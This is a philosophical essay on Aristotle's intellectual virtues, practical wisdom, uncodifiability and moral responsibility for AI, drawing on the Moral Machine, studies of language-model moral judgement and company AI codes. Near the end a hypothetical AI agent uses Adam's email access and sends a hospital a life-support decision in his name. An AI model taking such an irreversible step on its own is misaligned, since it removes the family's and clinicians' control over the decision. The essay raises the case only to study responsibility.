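# Aristotle's Dianoetic Virtues as a Foundation for Responsible AI

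## The paper's question and the Aristotelian ideas behind it

The dianoetic virtues are the excellences of intellect that Aristotle discusses in most of Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* (NE): scientific knowledge, intuitive reason, philosophical wisdom, craft and practical wisdom. In 2021 four Romanian philosophers proposed them as a foundation for Responsible AI, the field of research and policy on how people can build and use artificial intelligence ethically. The OECD's policy observatory listed more than 300 AI initiatives on ethics and responsibility, but Constantinescu, Voinea and colleagues observed in *Understanding responsibility in Responsible AI* (2021) that neither researchers nor industry agreed on what responsibility for AI meant.

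The paper is about moral responsibility, the kind that makes an agent open to praise or blame. A storm can be responsible for a power cut without being open to blame. When a machine misdiagnoses a patient or runs over a pedestrian, people want someone to answer for it, but it can be hard to say who should.

### Who answers for a machine that learns

Before blaming someone, philosophers usually ask whether she knew what she was doing and whether she was free to do otherwise. Both conditions go back to Book III, where Aristotle separates acts that deserve praise or blame from those that deserve pardon. At NE III.1 he excuses an act under compulsion, whose origin lies outside the agent, as when a wind carries somebody off. He also excuses an act that comes from ignorance of the particular circumstances: what one is doing, to whom, with what instrument, to what end, and in what manner. One of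 his examples is a man who fired a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked. He does not excuse ignorance of right and wrong in general, or ignorance that comes from carelessness. At NE III.5 he mentions double penalties for drunken offenders, who could have avoided getting drunk.

For ordinary machines, these conditions give clear answers. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias (2004) gives this example in *The responsibility gap* and explains the difference by who has control. The manufacturer transfers control to the user through an operating manual, written or implicit, that describes how the device will behave. The manufacturer keeps control of, and responsibility for, any behavior the manual doesn't describe.

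A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since installation. It may be possible to prove that the algorithm will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but nobody can predict from such a proof what the lift will do on a given afternoon. Nobody had enough control over the lift to take responsibility for what it did, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap.

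The gap Matthias describes arises even when programmers are careful. A programmer who writes every line can find a fault and fix it, but a neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights that its makers cannot simply read. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors in order to learn, so its designer must permit them. A human supervisor cannot always close the gap either. Matthias describes a program for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas that have no senior pathologist; if one were there to check every result, nobody would need the program. He concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer who fails to advertise the dangers may be responsible for selling the machine, but that is different from being responsible for what it did on the 34th floor. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

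Responsibility is sometimes hard to assign because too many parties could bear it. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, the philosopher of technology Mark Coeckelbergh (2019) lists those who might be responsible: the software developers, the carmaker, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the State of Arizona as regulator. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands". Even if all of them share the responsibility, it is still unclear how much each one bears, and some have an interest in playing down their part.

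Coeckelbergh adds a problem of "many things". An aircraft or a car combines software and hardware from many sources, and an accident can result from how the parts interact. One of his examples is the crash of Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, to which a malfunctioning sensor and flawed flight software both contributed. When one of the parts is an AI system, it may be unclear whether the AI caused the accident at all. He also picks out the instrument, an item on Aristotle's list that philosophers tend to skip. A judge who relies on a program's estimate of a defendant's risk of reoffending, without knowing how the program reached it, is in one sense ignorant of what she is doing.

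Coeckelbergh assumes throughout that only human beings can be responsible, and says he does so to set that question aside. The 2021 paper offers an Aristotelian argument for this claim.

### The thesis and its three levels

Mihaela Constantinescu and Constantin Vică teach philosophy at the University of Bucharest. Radu Uszkai and Cristina Voinea were at the Bucharest University of Economic Studies when the paper appeared, and Voinea has since moved to the Uehiro Oxford Institute. The paper came out of a project on collective moral responsibility "from organizations to artificial systems", which Constantinescu led in 2021 and 2022. The project's grant was 85,000 euros, according to her University of Bucharest *Curriculum Vitae*.

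Constantinescu and colleagues start from the idea that acting well means taking the right action, in the right circumstances, for the right reasons. Judging the circumstances takes phronesis, or practical wisdom, which they think no set of rules can replace. They allow that an AI system might display some of the other intellectual virtues, but they hold that it lacks phronesis and so cannot have virtues of character, which moral responsibility requires. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who build and deploy AI, and they need the virtues that the machine lacks. A member of the team later described responsibility as "a purely human affair, one that we humans find very hard to achieve" in an essay for SEFI, a European society for engineering education.

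The authors apply this at three levels, which they take from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. A toy robot for children can illustrate them:

- Ethics by design is about the system's own reasoning. Could the robot itself judge whether a child's secret ought to reach a parent?
- Ethics in design is about how people build the system. Should the team give the robot a human face? Constantinescu and colleagues count this as an ethical decision, especially when the users are children.
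- Ethics for designers is about the character of the people on the team and how they see their role. Would they notice that the face was an ethical decision in the first place?

### Aristotle's map of the soul

The thesis draws on Aristotle's psychology. In NE I.13, he distinguishes a rational and a non-rational part of the soul, and leaves open whether they are separate parts or two aspects of one thing, like the convex and concave sides of a curve. The non-rational part includes the power of nutrition and growth, which even embryos have and which plays no role in human virtue. It also includes desire, which does not reason but can follow reason, as a child obeys a father. Aristotle's evidence is ordinary inner conflict. A weak-willed person knows what would be best but is pulled the other way, like someone with a paralysed limb who means to move it right and sees it go left. Yet warning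 and scolding people sometimes works, which would be odd if reasons had no effect on desire.

Virtue divides in the same way. Ethical virtues, such as courage and temperance, are excellences of desire when it follows reason, while dianoetic virtues are excellences of reason itself.

At NE VI.1 Aristotle divides reason into two parts as well. One part contemplates what could not be otherwise, such as the truths of geometry, which nobody deliberates about. The other calculates about what could be otherwise, including everything a person might make or do.

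*Episteme*, *nous* and *sophia* belong to the contemplative part. Episteme, or scientific knowledge, is knowledge that one can demonstrate. A pupil has episteme that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles only if she can prove it, not if she has merely heard it. We grasp the starting points of proofs through nous, or intuitive reason, as when someone just sees that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. Sophia, or philosophical wisdom, is episteme and nous combined and directed at the highest objects. Aristotle's examples of people with sophia are Thales and Anaxagoras, who were reputed to know marvellous things but not what was good for them.

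*Techne* and phronesis belong to the calculating part. Techne is reasoned skill in making things; a carpenter has it if she knows why one joint will hold and another won't. Phronesis is about acting, and it concerns the good life as a whole rather than one part of it, such as health or strength. Aristotle's model is the statesman Pericles. An everyday example is a parent who can tell when an unhappy teenager wants advice and when she wants to be left alone. At NE VI.5 Aristotle distinguishes techne from phronesis by comparing deliberate and accidental errors. A carpenter who makes a crooked table on purpose is a better carpenter than one who does so by accident, but a man who wrongs his friend on purpose is worse than one who does so by mistake.

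Phronesis also takes longer to acquire. Aristotle observes at NE VI.8 that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but no one expects to find practical wisdom in them. Mathematical objects "exist by abstraction", so a bright young person can understand them without much experience. Phronesis requires a grasp of particulars as well as general truths, and particulars become familiar only through experience, which takes time. Aristotle adds that on subjects whose first principles come from experience, the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language". At NE VI.7 he uses diet to illustrate why particulars matter. Someone who knows that light meats are wholesome, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who knows only that chicken is wholesome.

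### How character and practical wisdom depend on each other

Ethical virtue, by contrast, is acquired through habit. Aristotle argues in NE II.1 that it does not come by nature, since people change with practice, whereas nobody can train a stone to rise by throwing it upwards ten thousand times. Nature makes people able to receive the virtues, and habit completes the process. People become just by doing just things, as builders become builders by building.

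Aristotle thinks some people are inclined from birth to be brave or fair, and that children and animals can have such dispositions too. At NE VI.13 he calls this natural virtue and considers it dangerous on its own, comparing it to a strong body that falls heavily because it cannot see. Virtue in the strict sense needs *prohairesis*, a choice reached by deliberation. Children and animals act voluntarily (NE III.2), but they do not choose in this sense. At NE III.3 Aristotle describes choice as a deliberate desire for something in one's own power, so it requires both parts of the soul.

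This is why Aristotle includes choice and practical wisdom in his definition of ethical virtue. At NE II.6 he defines it as a state of character concerned with choice, lying in a mean "relative to us", which reason determines as a practically wise person would determine it. This mean depends on the person and the situation, so it can't be found by taking an average. If ten pounds of food are too much for an athlete and two are too little, it does not follow that the trainer should order six, because six may be too little for Milo, the famous wrestler, and too much for a beginner. The trainer has to consider the individual athlete, just as someone has to judge how angry a particular person should be at an insult on a particular occasion.

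So ethical virtue needs phronesis. Phronesis also needs ethical virtue, and Aristotle explains why by contrasting phronesis with cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. At NE VI.12 he grants that phronesis requires cleverness, but a swindler can be clever too. The swindler's calculation may be flawless and still not count as good deliberation, because it gets him something bad. He lacks the right goal because his bad character has hidden it from him. As Aristotle puts it, "wickedness perverts us" about the starting points of action. Virtue gives us the right goal, and phronesis lets us work out how to achieve it. Aristotle therefore concludes at NE VI.13 that nobody can be good in the strict sense without phronesis, or have phronesis without ethical virtue. He goes further and claims that whoever has phronesis has all the ethical virtues.

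Aristotle resolves this apparent circularity through practice under guidance. In NE II.4, he points out that a learner can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or with prompting before she knows any grammar. Likewise, a child can do a just act without yet being just. To do it as a just person does, she must know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character. According to Constantinescu and colleagues, the child gets there by imitating good examples under the supervision of family, community and teachers until acting well becomes second nature.

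The example of a doctor giving bad news shows how these parts work together. Suppose a biopsy reveals that a patient's cancer has spread. The patient has come alone, late on a Friday, and her daughter arrives tomorrow. The doctor's ability to interpret the result and her knowledge of the treatments belong to techne, since Aristotle considers medicine a craft. She does not deliberate about whether to help the patient, just as Aristotle's doctor at NE III.3 does not deliberate about whether to heal. Her honesty and kindness, formed over years of such conversations, at first with a senior colleague in the room, give her the aim of making sure the patient knows the truth and does not have to face it alone. She uses phronesis to work out how to achieve that aim. She notices that the patient has asked twice whether she can still travel in June, and suspects that the patient half knows already.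 She decides to tell her now, in plain words, to leave the survival figures until the patient asks for them, and to offer to go through everything again tomorrow with the daughter. That decision is a prohairesis because she has reached it through deliberation and wants to act on it.

Without phronesis, a doctor who has only natural kindness tells a patient that things seem hopeful because he cannot bear the look on her face. A doctor who is merely clever chooses the words most likely to get her into a drug trial that pays him for each recruit. A newly qualified doctor recites the recommended phrases in the recommended order, even though she stopped listening after the first one.

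The conditions from Book III apply to the same conversation. If the laboratory swapped two samples, the doctor has told a healthy woman that her cancer has spread. Aristotle would pardon the doctor if she had no way of knowing about the swap, but not if the correction was in the file and she had not bothered to open it.

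## Why moral context resists written rules

A hospital could write the newly qualified doctor a better script, with lines for patients who come alone, for Friday afternoons, and for patients who keep asking about June. Constantinescu and colleagues think no script will ever be long enough to cover every case. Much of their argument depends on this, because if rules could replace phronesis, a machine could follow them.

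### The hard problem of context

The 2021 paper has "hard problem of context" in its title but never defines the phrase. It presumably echoes the "hard problem of consciousness", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of why brain activity comes with experience at all. The paper uses "context" sometimes for the circumstances of an action, sometimes for the data on which engineers train a system, and sometimes for the business climate in which they work. The argument about phronesis depends on the first meaning.

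A toy robot that has to decide whether to pass on a child's secret can show why moral context is hard to capture in written rules. Its makers can easily give it more facts, such as the child's age or who else is in the room, but it is much harder to specify which facts matter. The robot should keep a secret about a birthday present, but it should probably tell a parent about a bruise, unless that parent caused it, in which case telling them may be the worst thing to do. Each new fact can reverse the decision, and nobody can list all such facts beforehand.

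On this reconstruction, the hard problem of context is that the moral importance of one fact depends on the other facts, in ways that no finite set of rules captures for every situation. Philosophers call this thesis uncodifiability. If it is true, a machine that only applies rules will sometimes go wrong, however good the rules are.

### Three objections to top-down ethics

A top-down approach derives conduct from stated principles, such as Kant's or the utilitarian rule to maximize total happiness. A bottom-up approach develops conduct through experience of particular cases. Constantinescu and colleagues consider most published AI guidelines top-down and raise three objections.

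One objection to giving machines moral rules is that Kant and the utilitarians wrote for persons. Kant holds an agent responsible only if it can give laws to itself, so anyone who expects a Kantian program to make a machine's decisions responsible must assume that the machine is something like a person. This is a good reason not to call the machine responsible, but a weak reason not to give it rules. A hospital pump can follow a rule to stop at a maximum dose without anyone regarding it as a person. A machine with phronesis, or practical wisdom, would also have to resemble a person even more closely than one that follows rules.

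Another objection to written rules is that a team may feel its own ethical work is over once it has installed the approved principles. Responsibility then becomes a "tick-box exercise", a phrase the paper takes from the AI ethicist Thilo Hagendorff. This does happen, but it depends on how people use rules. Surgeons and pilots, for example, combine checklists with judgement.

"Aristotle's Dianoetic Virtues as a Foundation for Responsible AI" also points to problems within duty-based ethics and utilitarianism. Duties can conflict, as when a promise to keep a secret conflicts with the duty to protect a child. Utilitarianism faces the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that enjoys everything so much more than anyone else does that maximising happiness would mean giving it everything. These are real difficulties, but virtue ethics has similar ones. Honesty and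 kindness can conflict too, and the advice to do what a practically wise person would do mostly helps people who already know what such a person would do.

### The Moral Machine

*Aristotle's Dianoetic Virtues as a Foundation for Responsible AI* also argues from variation in moral judgement, and its main evidence is a website called the Moral Machine. Visitors to the site decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. Each session presented 13 accidents, and for each one the visitor chose whether the car would stay on course or swerve. The accidents varied in nine respects, including the number of victims, their age, their social status and whether they were crossing the road legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

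Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young character's chance of being spared was 49 percentage points higher than an old character's. The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
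- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some places with French influence.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. People in more unequal countries favored high-status characters more strongly, and people in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers.

Constantinescu and colleagues add evidence that people hold machines to shifting standards. People want a machine to minimise total harm when their own welfare is not at stake, but to respect strict duties when their own lives are at risk. They also judge a robot more harshly the more human it looks. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that hardly anyone sticks to one moral theory in every context, so the public will not accept machines with a single theory built in.

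"Aristotle's Dianoetic Virtues as a Foundation for Responsible AI" overstates one of the findings of Awad and colleagues. It claims that members of collectivist cultures are more prone to sacrifice the young for the old, but Awad and colleagues found only a weaker preference for sparing the young. Much of the variation in their data is in how strong people's preferences are. When they divided respondents by age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, no division produced groups with opposite preferences.

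Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) argued against using the survey to make policy in *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the philosopher John Harris accused the researchers of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions" and attacked the move from surveying public preferences to programming cars to follow them. Some of those preferences are ugly. Respondents tended to spare executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. Sparing younger people was one of the strongest preferences in the data, but Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age.

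The researchers accept much of this. Their respondents were self-selected, and the scenarios left no doubt about who the victims were or whether they would die. The researchers also conceded, in Behavioral Scientist's *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, that people's reported preferences may not lead to wise or just policy.

Even a perfect survey would not show that rules fail, though. Countries disagree about which side of the road to drive on, and a very short rule settles it. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that cars should follow the moral demands of each population instead of one ethical algorithm, but a programmer could do this using a table with a row for each country. The Moral Machine researchers summarised each country's answers in nine numbers. Uncodifiability is about whether anyone can write down even one person's moral outlook, so it could be true even if everybody agreed.

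### Aristotle and McDowell on exactness

Constantinescu and colleagues support the claim that ethics cannot be codified mainly with a remark by Terence Irwin, a translator of Aristotle, that general rules do not apply mechanically to particular situations. Aristotle himself gives reasons, beginning in NE I.3, where he warns that ethics can be only as exact as its subject allows. He observes that good things sometimes do harm. Wealth has ruined some people, and courage has ruined others, so general claims about such goods hold only for the most part. In NE II.2 he adds that particular cases are even less exact. No craft or precept covers them, so people have to consider what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do.

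In NE V.10, Aristotle applies this to law. A law has to be general, but on some matters no general statement is always right, so the legislator rightly writes for the usual case. When an exception arises, equity corrects the law, which means deciding as the legislator would have if he had been there. Aristotle compares such a decision to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. In the *Rhetoric* (I.13), he gives the example of a law against wounding with iron, which, read literally, would convict a man who hit someone while wearing a ring.

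Aristotle thought rules were necessary. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (II.6), he says that there is no right time or right way to commit adultery, theft or murder. In the *Rhetoric* (I.1), he recommends that laws leave judges as little to decide as possible. His reasons are that wise people are rare, that legislators have time to think, and that judges have to decide quickly about people they may like or hate.

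In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell argued that a moral outlook cannot be reduced to rules. If a thoughtful person wrote hers down as a set of rules, he held, she would eventually meet a case in which applying them mechanically seemed wrong to her. This could happen even if her outlook had not changed, because the rules never captured it.

McDowell argues that a virtuous person's verdicts in different cases can consistently express the same virtue without a formula. He uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who is told to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008. He insists that he is going on in the same way, and he could misunderstand any further instruction too. Most people write 1002 because they share a training and a sense of what counts as the same. If even arithmetic depends on this, demanding a formula for kindness is mere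 prejudice. McDowell writes that a virtuous person knows what to do "by being a certain kind of person".

This removes a reason for thinking that a moral code must exist, but it does not prove that none does. To support that stronger claim, McDowell relies on his readers' sense that exceptions will always turn up, which seems plausible for any code a person could read and apply.

Defenders of principles have a good reply. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), agreed that no rule settles every case, but held that some considerations always count. For example, a promise always gives a person some reason to keep it, even when something else matters more. On this view, principles identify the considerations that people then weigh using judgement.

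Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), start from the fact that people learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. They argue that people could not do this unless right acts shared a pattern, which a sufficiently long principle could state. McDowell would answer that only someone who already shares the relevant concerns can see the pattern. But if Jackson and his colleagues are correct, the examples contain a pattern for a learning machine to find.

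Constantinescu and colleagues also weaken their case by saying that the diversity of morality demands a "non-monotonic logic", in which new information can overturn a conclusion. For example, someone told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, then withdraws the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Computer scientists have worked with such formal systems for decades. Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, argues that Aristotle saw the need for such reasoning and that his ideas about it could be formalised. Because a rule with exceptions is still a rule, Constantinescu and colleagues need the stronger claim that the exceptions never run out.

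### Two junctions in Bucharest

Radu Uszkai, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since looked at how this works in traffic. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* (Gibea and Uszkai, 2026) describes a road in Bucharest where three lanes widen into four, with lanes 3 and 4 for turning right. At rush hour most drivers want to turn right, and lanes 2 and 3 jam. Conscientious drivers queue in lane 3. Others drive up lane 2 and move into lane 4 where it opens (point C in the paper). Some drivers from lane 3 want to enter lane 4 there too.

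According to Gibea and Uszkai, no traffic rule sets who has priority at point C. Drivers in lane 3 may regard those from lane 2 as free-riders, and sometimes block them. The drivers from lane 2 are breaking no priority rule and use road space that would otherwise stay empty, but they hold up people in lane 2 who want to go straight ahead. Gibea and Uszkai think that a driver with phronesis would see that the dilemma is real, refrain from blaming the others, and get through without taking unnecessary risks.

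The same problem already arises when engineers train a self-driving car. If they filter its training data by the traffic rules, the car may stay in lane 3 even when lane 2 would be better for everyone. If they let it learn from what drivers do, somebody has to label the drivers from lane 2 as free-riders or sensible people, and the rules do not settle that either.

The authorities eventually solved the problem with a barrier that keeps cars from lane 3 in their lane and lets cars from lane 2 merge freely into lane 4. So a more specific rule did close the gap, at least for now, though Gibea and Uszkai point out that the barrier could become a nuisance if more traffic heads for the overpass ahead. Still, one incomplete set of rules does not show that every set must be incomplete.

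Their other junction is closer to Aristotle's equity, because there the rules do cover the situation and drivers ignore them. Cars in lane 2 are supposed to wait for cars in lane 3, and a painted island closes off part of the road. Following these rules at rush hour would produce a long queue, so drivers in lane 3 cut across the island to reach the extra lanes beyond it, which leaves room for the cars from lane 2. Gibea and Uszkai consider this wise and say that it endangers nobody, but they give no accident figures, and visitors who don't know the convention might feel less safe.

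They also call both cases "non-moral dilemmas", which limits what the junctions can show about ethics. But a driver who blocks others out of indignation clearly thinks something moral is at stake.

### Learning what nobody can write down

Gibea and Uszkai want engineers to train cars on the behavior of wise local drivers, so that the cars acquire "functional" phronesis, meaning they would behave wisely without understanding. One of them, who also co-wrote the 2021 paper, now accepts that a machine might learn from examples what no traffic code contains.

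Most people can recognise a friend's face or hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule they use. Neural networks also recognise faces without anyone having written down the rule. Aristotle's account of moral education relies more on practice and good examples than on instructions. The impossibility of fully writing moral judgment down as rules is therefore a problem for a machine that works from a list of principles, but a machine trained on millions of cases won't necessarily fail.

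McDowell's argument that ethics is uncodifiable is about principles that a person could state and apply. A trained network is a finite set of numbers and operations, but these are not principles in that sense, so the argument does not rule out a computer mastering ethics. If the numbers counted as a code, a complete description of a virtuous person's brain might count as one too, in which case human ethics would also be codifiable.

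Experiments can test whether machines do learn to judge context. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, asked six language models to identify what was morally relevant in short stories, and had members of the public compare the answers with human ones. On 12 stories from earlier research, four models beat ordinary people and none did worse. The researchers then wrote 12 new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details. On these, three of the six models did significantly worse than ordinary people, and none did better. Professional philosophers also did no better than ordinary people. The human answers had an advantage because the researchers had picked the best one for each story.

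Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer ones on 1,000 cases. They asked each model to list the morally relevant features of a case, then added noise, such as irrelevant details, an emotional story or an unrelated chat, and asked again. A program scored how similar in meaning the two lists were. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what the list was about. As the researchers acknowledge, a model that gave the same bland list every time would also pass, so the test measures consistency more than insight.

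Small models can be far less steady in their moral choices than large ones. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral questions. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of choosing the moral option by more than 30% on average, even when the right answer was obvious. The much larger GPT-4.1 showed no significant effect in several of the tests.

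A phronimos has to respond to what matters and ignore what does not. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on 302 dilemmas in which one option broke a moral rule, such as the rule against killing. They then changed the descriptions by spelling out the good consequences of breaking the rule, describing the suffering more vividly, or turning a stranger into a relative. Nearly all the models became more likely to favor breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

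People shifted too. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, adding a personal relationship moved respondents most, by 12 points, and adding consequences moved them least, by 8. Consequences had the strongest effect on most models. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift when they did.

Sauter and Schirmer leave open how much context should change a good judge's decision. It seems reasonable to do more for one's own child than for a stranger, but a louder scream is not obviously a better reason to help. They could also raise or lower one small model's sensitivity by adjusting its internal activity. This suggests they may have measured a general readiness to bend rules rather than an understanding of when to bend them.

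Constantinescu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AI systems without a "contextual capacity" were bound to fail. Language models now have such a capacity, at least when they judge written cases. These studies don't establish that the models use it well or would act on it.

### Rules and judgement in company documents

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours good values and judgement over strict rules. Its argument, which is close to Aristotle's on equity, is that rules don't cover every situation and that following them rigidly can defeat their purpose. One of its examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic, even when this would not help the person.

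The constitution also lists a few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for them, such as helping anyone make biological weapons capable of mass casualties. It also gives very high priority to human oversight. Anthropic has some fixed rules because they are predictable and harder for users to talk a model out of. Aristotle made a similar point about judges, who decide in a hurry and in front of people who want something from them.

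Microsoft relies more on fixed priorities in its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A car built on the same principle would wait in the queue at the painted island. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

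## Why the authors hold that AI systems cannot be responsible

Suppose a machine did learn to judge context as well as a sensible person does. Constantinescu and colleagues would still not hold it responsible for its decisions. Their 2021 argument for this takes up little more than a paragraph, so it helps to write out the steps:

1. AI systems may display episteme or nous, which require only study.
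2. Phronesis requires practice, and AI systems lack it.
3. Without phronesis, an agent cannot have ethical virtues.
4. Ethical virtues also grow out of desire, and AI systems have no desires.
5. So AI systems have no ethical virtues.
6. So AI systems cannot be morally responsible for what they do.

The remark about episteme and nous is a concession, and nothing else depends on it. It may be too generous, because the kind of nous Aristotle describes at NE VI.11 takes more than study. He says that it comes with age, and he advises listening to experienced people even when they cannot prove what they say.

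The authors write only that AI systems "face a real challenge" with phronesis, or practical wisdom, but two sentences later they treat the systems as lacking it. They don't explain why a machine could not get the practice that phronesis requires. A learning system can go through more cases in a week than a doctor sees in a career, so the authors need some reason why this doesn't count as practice.

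The claim about desire is more fundamental. For Aristotle, ethical virtue is desire trained to follow reason. A courageous person feels fear, but through years of practice she has come to fear the right things to the right degree. If a system has no desires or fears, practice has nothing to shape. On this view, an AI system is further from courage than a dog is, because a dog at least has appetites.

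### The swindler has no phronesis either

The last step of the argument has a problem. If lacking phronesis and ethical virtue were enough to excuse an AI system from responsibility, it would also excuse Aristotle's clever swindler, who lacks both.

Aristotle does not excuse wicked people for lacking phronesis. He writes at NE III.5 that "wickedness is voluntary", because people make their own characters by what they repeatedly do. Someone who cheats often enough becomes unjust, and he may no longer be able to stop just by wishing to. Aristotle compares him to a man who has thrown a stone and can't call it back, although it was up to him whether to throw it. Aristotle's model of phronesis is Pericles, and so few people meet that standard that a rule excusing everyone without phronesis would leave hardly anybody to blame.

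Constantinescu and colleagues accept this when they write about people. On the page after their argument about AI, they say that praise and blame attach to acts that come from virtue or vice, and that someone who neglects her character now will be blameworthy for how she behaves later.

So the authors need a different premise, probably one about capacity. The swindler could have become honest. A better upbringing might have shaped his desires, and he deliberates before choosing his frauds. A system with no desires could never have become honest or dishonest, so praise and blame don't apply to it, just as they don't apply to a storm.

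This version of the argument is valid, but it now depends almost entirely on the claim about desire, and the authors devote only one sentence to that claim. An AI agent that tries one route to a goal, fails, and tries four more certainly behaves as if it wanted something. Aristotle would probably ask whether it feels anything, because in *On the Soul* (II.3) he ties appetite to pleasure and pain, which he thinks come with perception. Nobody knows how to test whether a neural network feels pleasure or pain.

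### Adam and the moral-advice app

The four authors returned to the question in 2022 with a more careful account, which they call the Moral Responsibility Test. They drew it from Aristotle's discussions of voluntary action and choice in NE III.1–5 and V.8–9. To be morally responsible for an outcome, an agent has to meet four conditions:

- Causation: it brings the outcome about through something that it starts and controls.
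- Freedom: it acts on its own will and intention, without coercion.
- Knowledge: it knows the relevant details of the situation.
- Deliberation: it has the capacity to judge the moral significance of what it does.

The authors test for causation and freedom first because these make something an agent, and only an agent can be a moral agent. They also present the test as a flowchart and a few lines of code, so that an advice program could take its user through the questions.

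The word "capacity" closes the gap in the 2021 argument. The swindler is able to judge the moral significance of fraud, even though he judges badly or doesn't bother, so he meets the condition and is to blame. A man who hits someone in a rage also meets it, and Aristotle blames him even though he never deliberated.

Unfortunately, the authors partly reopen the gap. They say that an agent who meets the conditions of knowledge and deliberation is a phronimos, and one of their reasons for holding that AI does not meet the deliberation condition is that it cannot develop phronesis, for which they cite their own 2021 paper. The swindler would fail by that standard too. The test works much better if one takes "capacity" literally and ignores the remark about the phronimos.

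They apply it to a case adapted from the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. He left no instructions, but he was a committed utilitarian who always put other people's interests before his own. If the doctors do nothing, Zack will die and his organs will save three people. If they intervene, he may live another ten years with a low quality of life. Adam doesn't know what to do, so he installs an app trained on philosophy and ethics journals. Moral experts have given it some basic constraints, and Adam enters his own values. He then follows the app's recommendation.

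The authors find that the app meets none of the conditions for responsibility. Adam causes the outcome, because he decided to consult the app and he gives or withholds consent. The app isn't free, because other people chose its data and its purpose. It lacks knowledge, because it depends on what Adam tells it about Zack and has no life of its own to draw on in deciding what to ask. It cannot deliberate, because it has no moral experience or moral personality. Adam is therefore fully responsible. He may even deserve more blame for a bad decision, and more praise for a good one, than someone without the app, because he had more help in seeing what was at stake.

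### The same case with an agent

The app in this story responds only when Adam types, but current AI systems can do much more by themselves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation organisation METR, found rapid progress in the abilities that matter for AI research. METR gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long it took them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original study, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Suppose Adam gives an AI agent access to his father's email and asks it to sort things out. The agent finds a letter in which Zack told an old friend what he thought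 about life support, writes to the friend to ask whether Zack ever changed his mind, and sends the hospital a decision in Adam's name.

This weakens the conclusion about knowledge, because the agent no longer depends on what Adam happens to mention. It still has no personal history with Zack, but neither does a hospital ethicist who first met the family that morning, and people would blame her for careless advice.

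Causation also becomes doubtful, because the authors' best point was that Adam always decides whether to act on the advice, and here he doesn't. They could reply that he set the purpose and the agent merely served it. But a contract killer also serves someone else's purpose, and we don't excuse him for that.

Their claim that AI systems lack freedom is more plausible, although their illustration is odd. They compare the app to a voter threatened with death, not to one who has only read a newspaper article praising a candidate. But the threat overrides a preference the voter already has, and it is hard to say what preference the app has. A stronger argument is that developers choose a system's goals. Even an agent that picks its own steps did not choose the training that gave it its goals.

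People don't choose their upbringing either. Aristotle considers this objection at NE III.5 and answers that we are at least partly responsible for our own characters. If freedom requires helping to form one's own character, current AI agents probably still lack it.

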